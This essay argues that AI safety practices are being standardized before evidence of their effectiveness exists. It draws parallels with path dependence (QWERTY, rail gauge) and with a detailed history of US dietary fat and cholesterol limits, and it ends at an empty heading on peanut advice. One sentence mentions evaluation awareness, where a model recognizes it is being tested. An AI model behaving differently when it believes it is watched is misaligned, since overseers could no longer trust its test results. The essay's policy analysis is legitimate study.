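# The danger of standardizing AI safety practices before the evidence matures

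## What a safety standard is and how it can come too early

Safety standards for artificial intelligence are written specifications of how companies should build, test or control AI systems so that the systems do less harm. Most of these standards are very new. Since about 2023, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have been turning the practices of a small research field into published policies, numerical limits and, in a few places, law. Much of this effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the practices may well reduce risk, but for most of them nobody yet knows by how much. The central question is what happens when a practice becomes the official way to be safe before anyone has shown that it works.

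Official advice on diet went through a similar sequence decades earlier. People in both fields use "standard" loosely, but standards bodies define it more strictly. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves after reaching consensus. A note adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This is only an aspiration, since a committee can reach consensus long before the science has consolidated. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of Croatia's standards institute, puts standards, codes of practice and regulations under one heading, "normative document". The three differ mainly in the consequences of ignoring them.

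| Term | Meaning | AI example | Dietary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Official advice that nobody has to follow | The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, as advice to the public |
| Best practice | A way of working that practitioners recommend, whether or not anyone has tested its effect | Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses | A doctor's suggestion to replace butter with margarine |
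| Threshold | A number or described capability at which extra duties begin | 10^25 training operations, in the EU's AI Act | 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day, for decades the ceiling in US advice |
| Voluntary standard | A shared specification that organisations choose to follow | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI systems | The American Heart Association's Heart-Check mark for packaged food |
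| Legally referenced standard | A specification that a law points to | A harmonised standard under the AI Act | The *Dietary Guidelines* again, which US law obliges school lunches to reflect |

The *Dietary Guidelines* appear twice because they are advice to a shopper but close to an order for a school kitchen. A harmonised standard has even more legal force. The European Commission requests it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal in support of a specific law. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity").

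"Best practice" is the term most likely to mislead, because it sounds like a finding. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) offers a set of best practices for evaluations, the structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. According to its abstract, the field had yet to agree on what a good evaluation is. Publishing such a list is not dishonest, since practitioners have to work somehow and writing down what they do helps others. It becomes a problem when people who later rely on the list treat it as settled.

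### From habit to law

The most common width of railway track began as one engineer's habit. George Stephenson, the British engineer, laid his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that Stephenson did not try to find the best width for the new locomotives. Other builders then took his Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, as their model of best practice. Over half of the world's railway routes now use this width, though engineers have mostly preferred a broader one.

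In AI, safety practices went from company policy to law in about two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. From 2023, several developers published safety frameworks, which are company policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. A typical clause commits the company to tighter security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers pledged to publish such frameworks, and during 2025 twelve companies issued or updated one. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary text that helps them comply with the AI Act. By then California had also passed a law that requires some disclosure about the risks of frontier models.

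*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes further steps towards a standard. Companies would first agree, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, on the early capabilities that should trigger precautions. National or, preferably, international standards bodies would then take over and refine the result. US dietary advice developed in a similar way. A heart association adopted researchers' hypotheses, which then passed into federal guidelines and finally into school meals.

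Every stage adds people who rely on the text, but at no stage must anyone test whether the practice reduces harm. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well current AI risk management works in the real world, partly because companies report few incidents. They also found no established way to check a developer's own pre-release judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### Grades of evidence

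How firmly an authority should make a practice standard depends a good deal on the kind of evidence behind it. Medical researchers rank evidence roughly by how well it rules out other explanations.

Expert judgement is the quickest kind of evidence to get, and sometimes the only kind available. People who understand a mechanism reason about what ought to work, but their agreement can mislead if they all share an untested premise.

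Researchers can also observe groups. They might count heart attacks among people who eat little saturated fat and people who eat a lot. But people who watch their diet may also smoke less, exercise more and see a doctor sooner, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measured. Comparing AI companies that red-team with those that don't would have the same flaw, since a company that red-teams is probably careful in other ways too.

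A randomized trial deals with this by assigning people at random to the practice or the alternative. The two groups then differ systematically only in the practice, so researchers can attribute to it any difference in outcome larger than chance would explain. But trials are expensive, participants drift off their assigned diet, and a two-year trial may miss a disease that takes twenty years to develop.

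Even a well-run trial can measure the wrong thing. A surrogate is an easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, as blood cholesterol does for heart attacks. Cardiologists learned the danger of relying on surrogates around 1990, from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than patients who took a placebo.

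AI safety relies heavily on surrogate measures, such as evaluation scores used in place of evidence about behaviour in the world. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. The gap can widen when a model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Red-teaming results also vary with the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack. Researchers can run randomized trials on narrow questions, such as whether access to a chatbot helps novices with a laboratory task. But the catastrophes that safety frameworks aim to prevent have not happened, so trials cannot count them. Requiring trial evidence for every part of an AI standard would in effect delay the standard indefinitely.

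### Path dependence and the QWERTY dispute

Economists who study path dependence, the lasting influence of early choices on later outcomes, have given reasons to doubt that authorities who adopt a weak practice now will automatically replace it when a better one comes along.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a contest between techniques that each improve as more people adopt them. In Puffert's numerical version, some people lean towards technique A, and get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from technique B when nobody has adopted either. The rest lean towards B, and their payoffs are reversed. Every ten adoptions of a technique add 1 to its payoff for everybody who comes later. People arrive in random order and choose the technique with the higher payoff. Both techniques spread at first. But once A happens to lead by more than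 20 adoptions, the payoff it gains from that lead exceeds the 2-point difference in taste. Even people who lean towards B then choose A, and B gains no more adopters.

Neither technique is better overall in that version, but Arthur also considered a case in which one is. Everyone gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B when both are untried, and every ten adoptions of a technique raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards, because B's payoff stays at 4 while nobody uses it. Had people chosen B instead, its payoff would have matched A's after 30 adoptions. After 90, it would have been 31, compared with 19 for A after the same number. If payoffs rise evenly between those steps, the first hundred adopters get about 1,495 in total from A and would have got about 1,885 from B.

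Safety tests could become locked in the same way. As people use a cheap test that exists today, they train staff, write software and collect scores for comparison, while a better test that needs years of use to mature has none of this support. Arthur also found that expectations can make lock-in worse, and a company that expects a certain test to become law has good reason to build around it early.

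The QWERTY keyboard is the famous real-world example. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, whose typewriter of the late 1860s jammed when neighbouring typebars clashed. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs avoided the jamming altogether. Then touch typing arrived, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, so new typists learned that layout, expecting to use it at work.

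David named three causes. Typists' training had to match the machine's keyboard (technical interrelatedness), a layout became cheaper to use as it spread (economies of scale), and typists could not easily unlearn the layout they knew (quasi-irreversibility of investment). He concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

David judged the system wrong by comparing it with the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s that recovered the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the evidence and found virtually nothing to show that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their account for a general audience in *Reason*, says they searched many libraries for the Navy study before finding a copy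 held by a pro-Dvorak organisation.

The Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard was poor. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines gained 75 percent in speed, and eighteen who retrained on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert, and by one account ran the experiment.

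Puffert's summary of the dispute seems fair. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, and the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman puts it at about 10 percent. Neither advantage is large enough to justify retraining. *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also quotes a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of a market staying with an inferior product. So the keyboard is weak support for the idea that bad standards persist. It is a rather good example of scholars continuing to cite a doubtful study, in some cases probably without having read it.

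Britain's coal wagons are a stronger example, and a closer parallel to AI safety, because a rule helped to keep a poor practice in place. Railways there hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Scott that modern wagons and matching equipment would have saved about 56 percent of operating costs. Regulation was part of the obstacle, because it obliged the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners. The change came quickly after the state took over both the railways and the collieries.

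Liebowitz and Margolis also objected on theoretical grounds that a remediable mistake should not last, because if people can see that B will be better, its owner can subsidise early adopters and recover the money later. This argument assumes foresight, which Puffert answers is usually lacking when people choose among unproven techniques. David had already warned that lock-in may come before anyone knows the payoffs. When an authority standardizes a safety practice before the evidence is in, foresight is missing by definition. Entrenchment is the process by which guidance becomes hard to change regardless of the evidence. The revision lag is the time between strong contrary evidence and a change to the guidance or the rules built on it.

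### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar dilemma for technologies as a whole. While a technology is young, society can steer it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then people have built jobs, investments and routines around the technology.

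The dilemma applies both to AI models and to the practices meant to keep them safe. A safety test is easy to change while only three companies use it, but at that stage nobody knows whether it works. By the time there is a long enough record to judge it, auditors may be selling it and legislators may have written it into statutes, which would make it harder to change.

Regulation has worked better than Collingridge's dilemma alone would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Some new technologies posed familiar risks, such as a new engine that emits known pollutants. In other cases, such as civil aviation, engineers built in layers of redundancy, and a small number of competent operators learned from minor failures. The article finds control harder where the causes of risk are newly discovered,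 where the danger depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit all of these descriptions, which is a reason to take the dilemma seriously.

Much of his advice, as Genus and Stirling present it, was to keep options open and prefer decisions that people can correct later. Sunset clauses and living guidelines both allow such correction. A law with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it, and a living guideline's editors update individual recommendations whenever important new evidence appears.

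### Two ways to be wrong

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice the evidence dilemma in AI policy. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had already adopted the term from an earlier edition of the international report.

Standardizing too early and waiting too long are both hard to recognize as mistakes while they are happening. A company that passes an official but uninformative test may stop looking for the danger, and its customers may become less careful too. The people harmed by waiting never learn that a rule could have protected them. How to weigh the two mistakes depends on how severe and how reversible the harm is. Some early measures mainly produce evidence, which makes the choice less stark. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus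 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up reporting arrangements that would help research by making frontier developers more transparent.

Diet is a useful comparison because both mistakes have had time to show their effects. Officials began advising whole populations on what to eat when the evidence was mostly expert judgement and observation of groups. Some of that advice became law, and randomized trials arrived years or decades later. For instance, doctors in several countries told parents to keep peanuts away from infants at risk of allergy, until a large trial found that eating peanuts early prevented most of the allergies. Researchers can also count heart attacks and allergies, so they can check afterwards what a given piece of advice did and how long officials took to change it.

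## US limits on dietary fat and cholesterol, 1968 to 2026

Heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, and it killed many men in their fifties with little warning. American health authorities tried to reduce it by telling the whole population what to eat. They settled on three daily limits: 300 milligrams of cholesterol, 30 percent of energy from total fat, and 10 percent of energy from saturated fat, the type common in meat, butter and cheese. By 2026 only the saturated-fat limit was still official advice in its original form.

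### The evidence behind the limits

All three limits came from the diet-heart hypothesis, which Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, did most to promote. Keys proposed that saturated fat and cholesterol in food raise blood cholesterol, which then collects in the artery walls and leads to heart attacks. By the 1970s researchers had reasonable evidence that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, and that people with high blood cholesterol have more heart attacks. They had much less evidence that changing people's diets would prevent heart attacks.

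In 1953 Keys published a graph of six countries in which deaths from heart disease rose steeply with the amount of fat in the food supply. Two American researchers, Jacob Yerushalmy and Herman Hilleboe, replied four years later that figures existed for 22 countries and that the link was much weaker when all 22 were included. Keys then organised a more careful comparison, the Seven Countries Study, in which his team followed 12,763 men in Europe, the United States and Japan. Populations that ate more saturated fat had more heart disease. But according to a critical review, *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, the researchers recorded the diets of fewer than 5 percent of the men. Keys also did not choose the countries at random, and populations such as the Finns and the Japanese differ in many ways besides how much saturated fat they eat.

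The committees behind the official advice had more evidence than Keys's study of seven countries, though critics sometimes unfairly write as if it all rested on that. They also had feeding experiments, which the nutrition researcher Alan Flanagan described in an episode of Sigma Nutrition Radio. Volunteers ate controlled meals, often for up to a month, while researchers varied the fat and kept the calories constant. Saturated fat raised blood cholesterol, mainly LDL cholesterol, the form most closely tied to heart disease. Polyunsaturated fat, plentiful in soya and sunflower oil, lowered blood cholesterol. In Framingham, Massachusetts, researchers had also followed residents for years and found more heart disease among people who started with high blood cholesterol.

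The committees lacked a large trial that changed people's diets and then counted heart attacks. The trials available were small, and most enrolled men who were already ill. *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones. A trial in Oslo followed 412 men for five years after a heart attack. Britain's Medical Research Council gave 85 grams of soya oil a day to about half of 393 men who had also had heart attacks. In Los Angeles, researchers changed the fat in the meals of 424 men in a veterans' home and compared them with 422 others over eight years. Some of these trials found fewer heart attacks among the men who ate vegetable oil, but none clearly showed that these men lived longer.

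The largest trial of the period ran in Minnesota from 1968 to 1973. Researchers changed the fat in the meals of about half of 9,057 patients in mental hospitals and a nursing home. The new diet lowered the patients' blood cholesterol but did not reduce their heart attacks or deaths. The researchers did not publish the main results until 1989, too late to inform the early US limits.

### How the numbers became official

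The American Heart Association first advised people to eat less saturated fat in 1961. In 1968 it added limits of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day and three egg yolks a week.

Congress became involved through the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, led by George McGovern of South Dakota. Its members had personal reasons for interest in the subject, as eight senators died in office of heart disease during the 1960s and 1970s, according to MPR News' *Why we got fatter during the fat-free boom* (2014). In January 1977 McGovern presented the committee's *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977) as the first comprehensive federal statement on risks in the American diet. The committee wanted Americans to reduce fat from about 40 percent of their energy to 30 percent, split evenly among saturated, monounsaturated and polyunsaturated fat, which gave saturated fat its limit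 of 10 percent. It also recommended limiting cholesterol to 300 milligrams a day and eating less sugar and more fruit, vegetables and whole grains.

The first edition lasted less than a year. Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who advised the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, recalled in an interview on the website Food Politics that the nutrition societies were "aghast" that politicians had published such a thing. McGovern sought opinions from about 50 experts, and many were negative. The second edition, published in December 1977, omitted the advice to eat less meat, which senators from farming states had disliked. Hegsted wrote in a recollection on the same site that he still thought the advice correct but had not objected to removing it, because he knew there was very little direct evidence for it. In a new foreword, three members of the committee welcomed the debate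 and stressed the need for "continuous assessment" of the science.

Federal departments took over in 1980 with the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which advised people to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol but gave no numerical limits. The 1990 edition restored them, at 30 percent for fat and less than 10 percent for saturated fat. By 1995, US agencies and the heart association had also agreed on a limit of 300 milligrams for cholesterol, which also appeared on food labels.

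| Limit | Origin | Later changes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol, 300 mg a day | American Heart Association, 1968 | Dropped from the *Guidelines* in 2015 | No numerical limit |
| Total fat, 30 percent of energy | Senate committee, 1977; *Guidelines*, 1990 | Range of 20 to 35 percent from 2005; little emphasis from 2015 | No longer a central recommendation |
| Saturated fat, 10 percent of energy | Senate committee, 1977; *Guidelines*, 1990 | None | Less than 10 percent |

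### The dispute over how much proof was enough

Several prominent scientists thought the government was moving too fast. At a hearing, the nutritionist Robert Olson pleaded for "more research on the problem before we make announcements to the American public". McGovern answered that "senators don't have the luxury that the research scientist does" of waiting until every last shred of evidence is in. BackStory's *Segment from Health Nuts* includes the exchange, and its host introduced Olson as a paid consultant to the American Egg Board.

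McGovern's reply exaggerated what Olson was asking for, since far more than the last shred of evidence was missing. But he had a point about waiting, because nobody planned to run a definitive trial of diet and heart disease. A government panel had considered one in 1971 and advised against it, partly because it might have cost as much as a billion dollars.

Edward Ahrens of Rockefeller University, who had run some of the early feeding experiments, objected that it was premature to give everybody one prescription because people respond very differently to the same diet. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, complained to Congress that the government was proposing an enormous experiment on its citizens with little reason to expect a benefit. In 1980 *Toward Healthful Diets*, a report by the Academy's Food and Nutrition Board, found no good reason for healthy adults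 to restrict cholesterol. Critics attacked the report because some of the Board's members had consulted for the food industry.

Two years later a different committee of the same Academy published dietary advice to reduce the risk of cancer, although the Board had found no sound basis for such advice. *National Academy of Sciences' Reports On Diet And Health*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced the contradiction to scientists' different philosophies about how much evidence dietary advice requires. The same difference explains much of the argument over heart disease. When the goals came out, Hegsted had said the question was why Americans should *not* change their diet, since he could see no risk in eating less fat and cholesterol. Handler and Olson thought that anyone advising a whole country should first show that the advice works.

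Hegsted's position depended on the advice to eat less saturated fat being harmless even if it was wrong, and this was not quite true. Many people replaced butter with margarine made from partially hydrogenated oil. Partial hydrogenation creates trans fats, which raise LDL cholesterol and lower HDL cholesterol, the form associated with a lower risk of heart disease. Researchers established these effects only around 1990. People who cut back on saturated fat have to eat something else instead, and in the 1970s nobody had tested all of the likely substitutes.

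In 2015 Zoë Harcombe and colleagues revisited the dispute by pooling the trials published before 1983, when Britain adopted similar limits. FoodNavigator reported their results in *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'*. The six trials had 2,467 participants, all men. There were 370 deaths in the groups that changed their diet and 370 in the comparison groups. Heart disease killed 207 men in the diet groups and 216 in the comparison groups, although blood cholesterol fell more in the diet groups. None of the trials had tested the limits that governments later recommended. The researchers concluded that the advice "should not have been introduced".

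The description of the trials is useful, but the conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. About 30 percent of these men died during the trials, which shows how ill many were at the start. With about 200 heart deaths in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 40 in either direction, so the trials could have missed a reduction of nearly a fifth in heart deaths.

Other critics objected to relying only on trials. Christine Williams, a nutrition professor, argued in the University of Reading's *Expert comment* (2015) that dietary advice has to combine several kinds of evidence because long trials in healthy people are hard to run. She pointed to consistent results from animal studies, comparisons between countries and long-term observation. Jim Mann, in a response from the University of Otago (2015), added that Harcombe's team had left out some of the trial data. *Fat facts*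 (Truswell, 2015) noted that US death rates from heart disease began to fall quickly about seven years after the 1961 advice. Truswell had sat on the British committee that gave similar advice in 1976. The timing is weak evidence that the advice worked, since smoking also declined and treatment improved.

Williams and Truswell make a fair case that the committees had grounds to suspect saturated fat. But none of the evidence they cite supports limiting total fat to 30 percent rather than, say, 35 percent, and the limit on total fat was the first to lose its scientific support.

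### Total fat and the Women's Health Initiative

A large trial of low-fat eating finally took place in the 1990s, as part of the US government's Women's Health Initiative. It mainly tested whether a low-fat diet prevents cancer, but the researchers also counted heart attacks and strokes. *Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Howard, Van Horn and colleagues, 2006) reported on 48,835 women aged 50 to 79. The researchers randomly assigned 40 percent of them to a programme that aimed to cut fat to 20 percent of energy and add fruit, vegetables and grains. These women attended 18 group sessions in the first year and one every three months after that. The others received a copy of the *Dietary Guidelines* and no coaching.

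After an average of 8.1 years, the two groups had almost the same rate of heart disease. Each year 0.63 percent of the women in the low-fat group developed it, compared with 0.65 percent of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates over the whole period, was 0.97, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.06. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a 10 percent fall in heart disease to a 6 percent rise. The low-fat group did not have fewer strokes.

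The trial was less able to detect a benefit than its size suggests, though people often cite it as proof that low-fat diets do nothing for the heart. Howard and colleagues had expected a 14 percent fall in heart disease. But the women achieved only about 70 percent of the planned difference in fat intake, and heart disease was a third less common in the comparison group than the planners had assumed. As a result, the trial had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Seventy percent of 14 is about 10, so if the hypothesis were right, the women's actual diets should have reduced heart disease by roughly 10 percent, which the confidence interval barely includes.

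It was also a poor test of saturated fat, because the coaches did not single it out. Howard and colleagues checked the women's blood cholesterol against a formula that other researchers had derived from feeding experiments:

change in LDL = 1.28 × S − 0.24 × M − 0.55 × P

Here S, M and P are the changes in the percentage of energy from saturated, monounsaturated and polyunsaturated fat, with carbohydrate making up the difference. LDL is in milligrams per decilitre. Compared with the other women, those in the low-fat group cut saturated fat by 2.9 points, monounsaturated fat by 3.3 and polyunsaturated fat by 1.5. By the formula, eating less saturated fat should have lowered their LDL by 3.7, but eating less of the other two fats should have raised it by about 1.6, for a net fall of about 2. The measured fall was 3.55, from a starting level of over 130. If the women had instead moved 5 percent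 of their energy from saturated to polyunsaturated fat, the predicted fall would have been about 9.

A later analysis by Prentice, Aragaki and colleagues (2017), *Low-fat dietary pattern and cardiovascular disease*, divided the women by their health at the start of the trial. Women with normal blood pressure and no earlier heart disease or stroke had 30 percent less heart disease on the low-fat diet but 46 percent more strokes of the most common kind. Women who already had cardiovascular disease did worse on the diet. Prentice and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the two groups had used cholesterol-lowering drugs differently during the trial. They divided the women in 15 different ways, and a striking difference in one subgroup often disappears in repeat studies.

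Before Howard's results came out, the 2005 *Dietary Guidelines* had already replaced the 30 percent limit with a range of 20 to 35 percent, following a 2002 report from the Institute of Medicine. The 2015 edition gave total fat little attention. Nutrition scientists now broadly agree that the type of fat matters more than the total. According to Flanagan on Sigma Nutrition Radio, the researchers of the 1970s expected people who ate less fat overall to eat less saturated fat as well, and never blamed total fat itself for heart disease. If so, total fat was in effect a poor surrogate for saturated fat, because people could meet the target by giving up the vegetable oils that lower blood cholesterol.

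### Cholesterol and eggs

The 300-milligram limit on cholesterol lasted 47 years, and nobody seems to have recorded the reason for it. In *The Fifty Year Rehabilitation of the Egg*, McNamara (2015) found no explanation except that 300 milligrams was about half of what Americans were thought to eat in 1968. He had run the egg industry's research and education centre, so he had an interest in making the limit look arbitrary. Still, a committee that wanted people to eat less cholesterol, and had no data on what dose was harmful, could plausibly have chosen half of current intake.

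McNamara describes three weaknesses in the early evidence against cholesterol in food. Researchers often fed it to rabbits and other plant-eating animals, which are unusually sensitive to it. In experiments on people, they used very large amounts, such as six eggs a day for six weeks. When they compared populations, they could not easily separate the effects of cholesterol from those of saturated fat, since meat and dairy products contain both. Most people's bodies compensate for cholesterol in food by making less of their own, although about a quarter of people respond noticeably, according to *Personalized Lifestyle Medicine*. Canada, New Zealand, Korea and India never set a limit on cholesterol in food.

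In 1999, Frank Hu and colleagues published strong contrary evidence. They had followed more than 117,000 American men and women and found no difference in cardiovascular risk between those who ate one egg a week and those who ate one a day. The American Heart Association dropped its egg limit in 2002 but kept its limit of 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day. The federal cholesterol limit lasted until 2015, a delay of about 16 years from Hu's study.

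The committee that advised on the 2015 *Guidelines* justified the change by saying the evidence showed "no appreciable relationship" between cholesterol in food and cholesterol in the blood. It cited a report by the heart association and the American College of Cardiology, but that report had found only that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL. Some feeding studies do show that eating more cholesterol slightly raises blood cholesterol, as McNamara himself accepts. The final 2015 *Guidelines* were more cautious than the committee and still advised people to eat as little cholesterol as they could within a healthy diet.

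Later studies did not settle the matter. In 2019 Victor Zhong and colleagues combined six US studies that had followed 29,615 adults for a median of about 17 years. Each additional 300 milligrams of cholesterol eaten per day was associated with a 17 percent higher risk of cardiovascular disease, and each additional half an egg per day with a 6 percent higher risk. In 2020 Jean-Philippe Drouin-Chartier and colleagues reported on about 215,000 US health professionals followed for up to 32 years. People who ate at least one egg a day had a hazard ratio for cardiovascular disease of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.05) compared with people who hardly ever ate eggs.

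These results are hard to reconcile. Zhong's figures imply about 12 percent more disease from eating an egg a day, which is outside Drouin-Chartier's margin of error. One reason to give Drouin-Chartier's 2020 study more weight is that the health professionals in it updated their answers every few years, while Zhong's team relied on what people reported eating at the start of each study. Neither team could fully separate eggs from associated habits, such as eating bacon at breakfast. The introduction to *Egg Consumption*, a study of how many eggs people eat, describes most earlier research as finding at most a negligible effect on blood cholesterol for most people. The 300-milligram boundary therefore never had good support, but eating a lot of cholesterol may still carry a small risk.

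### Saturated fat

The saturated-fat limit has remained through every edition of the Dietary Guidelines, including the 2025–2030 one. Researchers still accept that saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol. *Top 10 dietary strategies for atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk reduction* explains that it does this by reducing the receptors that remove LDL from the blood. Researchers disagree about how many heart attacks people avoid by eating less saturated fat.

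The most influential analysis comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. In 2020 Lee Hooper and colleagues pooled 15 randomized trials, each at least two years long, with about 59,000 participants. They first reported 21 percent fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, when people ate less saturated fat, then revised the figure to 17 percent the same year (confidence interval 2 to 30 percent). They found little or no effect on deaths. For its own advice, the World Health Organization relied on an earlier edition, which had also reported 17 percent. According to *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease*, combined cardiovascular events was the only one of that edition's 12 outcomes with a statistically significant fall. Most participants in the 2020 review came from the Women's Health Initiative, whose low-fat programme did not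 target saturated fat.

Yamada and colleagues excluded that trial and others they thought unsuitable, leaving nine trials with 13,532 people. They found 15 percent fewer heart attacks, with a confidence interval from 29 percent fewer to 2 percent more. They concluded that doctors cannot at present recommend cutting saturated fat to prevent heart disease. That conclusion seems too strong, because their estimate is very close to Cochrane's and is less certain because it is based on fewer people. But they were right to criticize the quality of the trials. They rated none of the nine at low risk of bias, and in eight of them nobody took statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that many patients at risk now use.

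*Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) used broader criteria and included 17 trials with 66,337 people. It estimated that these interventions reduced non-fatal heart attacks by 14 percent, but the confidence interval again included no effect. In the trials where people mainly replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, the estimated reduction was 25 percent, and the interval narrowly excluded no effect.

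Steen and colleagues' main contribution was to examine who benefits from the diet. If it does reduce heart attacks by 14 percent, then among 1,000 people with a 2 percent risk of a heart attack over five years, it would prevent about three of the 20 expected. Among 1,000 people with a 25 percent risk, it would prevent 35 of 250. The researchers had decided in advance that preventing fewer than ten non-fatal events per 1,000 people was unimportant. They therefore concluded that people at low risk gain little or nothing over five years, while people at high risk may gain a good deal.

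This advice is sensible for an individual but less useful for a government. Three heart attacks per 1,000 people would add up to more than half a million among 200 million adults. Nita Forouhi of the University of Cambridge pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake* that five years is a short time for a disease that develops over decades. She thought it premature to change the limit. Tom Sanders of King's College London, who also defended the limit, said in the same collection that the Women's Health Initiative was the only trial large enough to detect an effect in people of average risk. Howard's estimate of a 40 percent chance suggests that even this trial was too small.

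Researchers disagree about saturated fat partly because they have asked different questions. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues, 2026) collected 32 earlier analyses, 23 of observational studies and nine of trials. Most found no significant link between saturated fat and cardiovascular disease. One of the best known, from 2010, compared people who ate more saturated fat with people who ate less, among nearly 348,000 participants, and found no clear difference in heart disease. But a 2009 analysis of almost as many people took into account what they ate in place of saturated fat. Heart disease was 13 percent less common when polyunsaturated fat replaced 5 percent of energy from saturated fat, and 7 percent more common when carbohydrate did. Averaging over both kinds of substitution can easily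 produce an effect near zero.

Mansfeldt and colleagues conclude that officials should give more attention to whole diets than to single nutrients. Their group included Nina Teicholz, a journalist who has campaigned against the official advice, and Robert Eckel, a former president of the American Heart Association, so the conclusion has some support from both sides. Their count of mostly neutral reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the reviews pooled the same studies. *The effect of replacing saturated fat with mostly n-6 polyunsaturated fat* attributes the benefit that earlier reviews found for polyunsaturated fat to badly controlled trials, in which the groups differed in more than the fat they ate.

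The advice to replace some saturated fat with vegetable oil has held up fairly well, especially for people at high risk. There is much less evidence for any particular limit on saturated fat. Mansfeldt and colleagues list a limit of 11 percent in Britain and 6 percent from the American Heart Association, while the European Food Safety Authority recommends eating as little saturated fat as possible.

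### Whether the advice caused obesity

Teicholz and some other critics also blame the guidelines for making Americans fat. The timing fits, since obesity rose sharply after about 1980. They argue that people who had learned to fear fat ate more sugar and refined starch instead, and that food companies encouraged this with products such as fat-free biscuits. In 2016 David Ludwig, an obesity researcher, wrote that the focus on reducing fat had directly contributed to the growing burden of chronic disease. Even Williams, who defends the limits, thinks there are justifiable concerns that sugar has replaced saturated fat.

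Americans probably did not eat less fat, however. Between the late 1970s and 2000, fat fell from 36.7 to 32.3 percent of men's energy intake and from 36.0 to 32.4 percent of women's, according to surveys cited in *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA*. But people also ate more in total, so the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly. The Senate committee had also recommended a large cut in sugar, and the second edition of its goals added a warning about obesity, quoted in *Compliance with U.S. Government Nutrition Advice and Concurrent Obesity Trends*.

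The best experimental evidence on weight again comes from the Women's Health Initiative. The programme did not aim for weight loss, but after three years the women in the low-fat group had lost a little weight while the others had gained a little, a difference of about 1.3 kilograms. Eating less fat and more carbohydrate evidently does not make people gain weight when nutritionists coach them to choose vegetables, fruit and grains. Nobody has run a comparable trial on people who heard only that fat was bad and bought products such as fat-free biscuits.

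## Advice to keep peanuts from infants, 1998 to 2017

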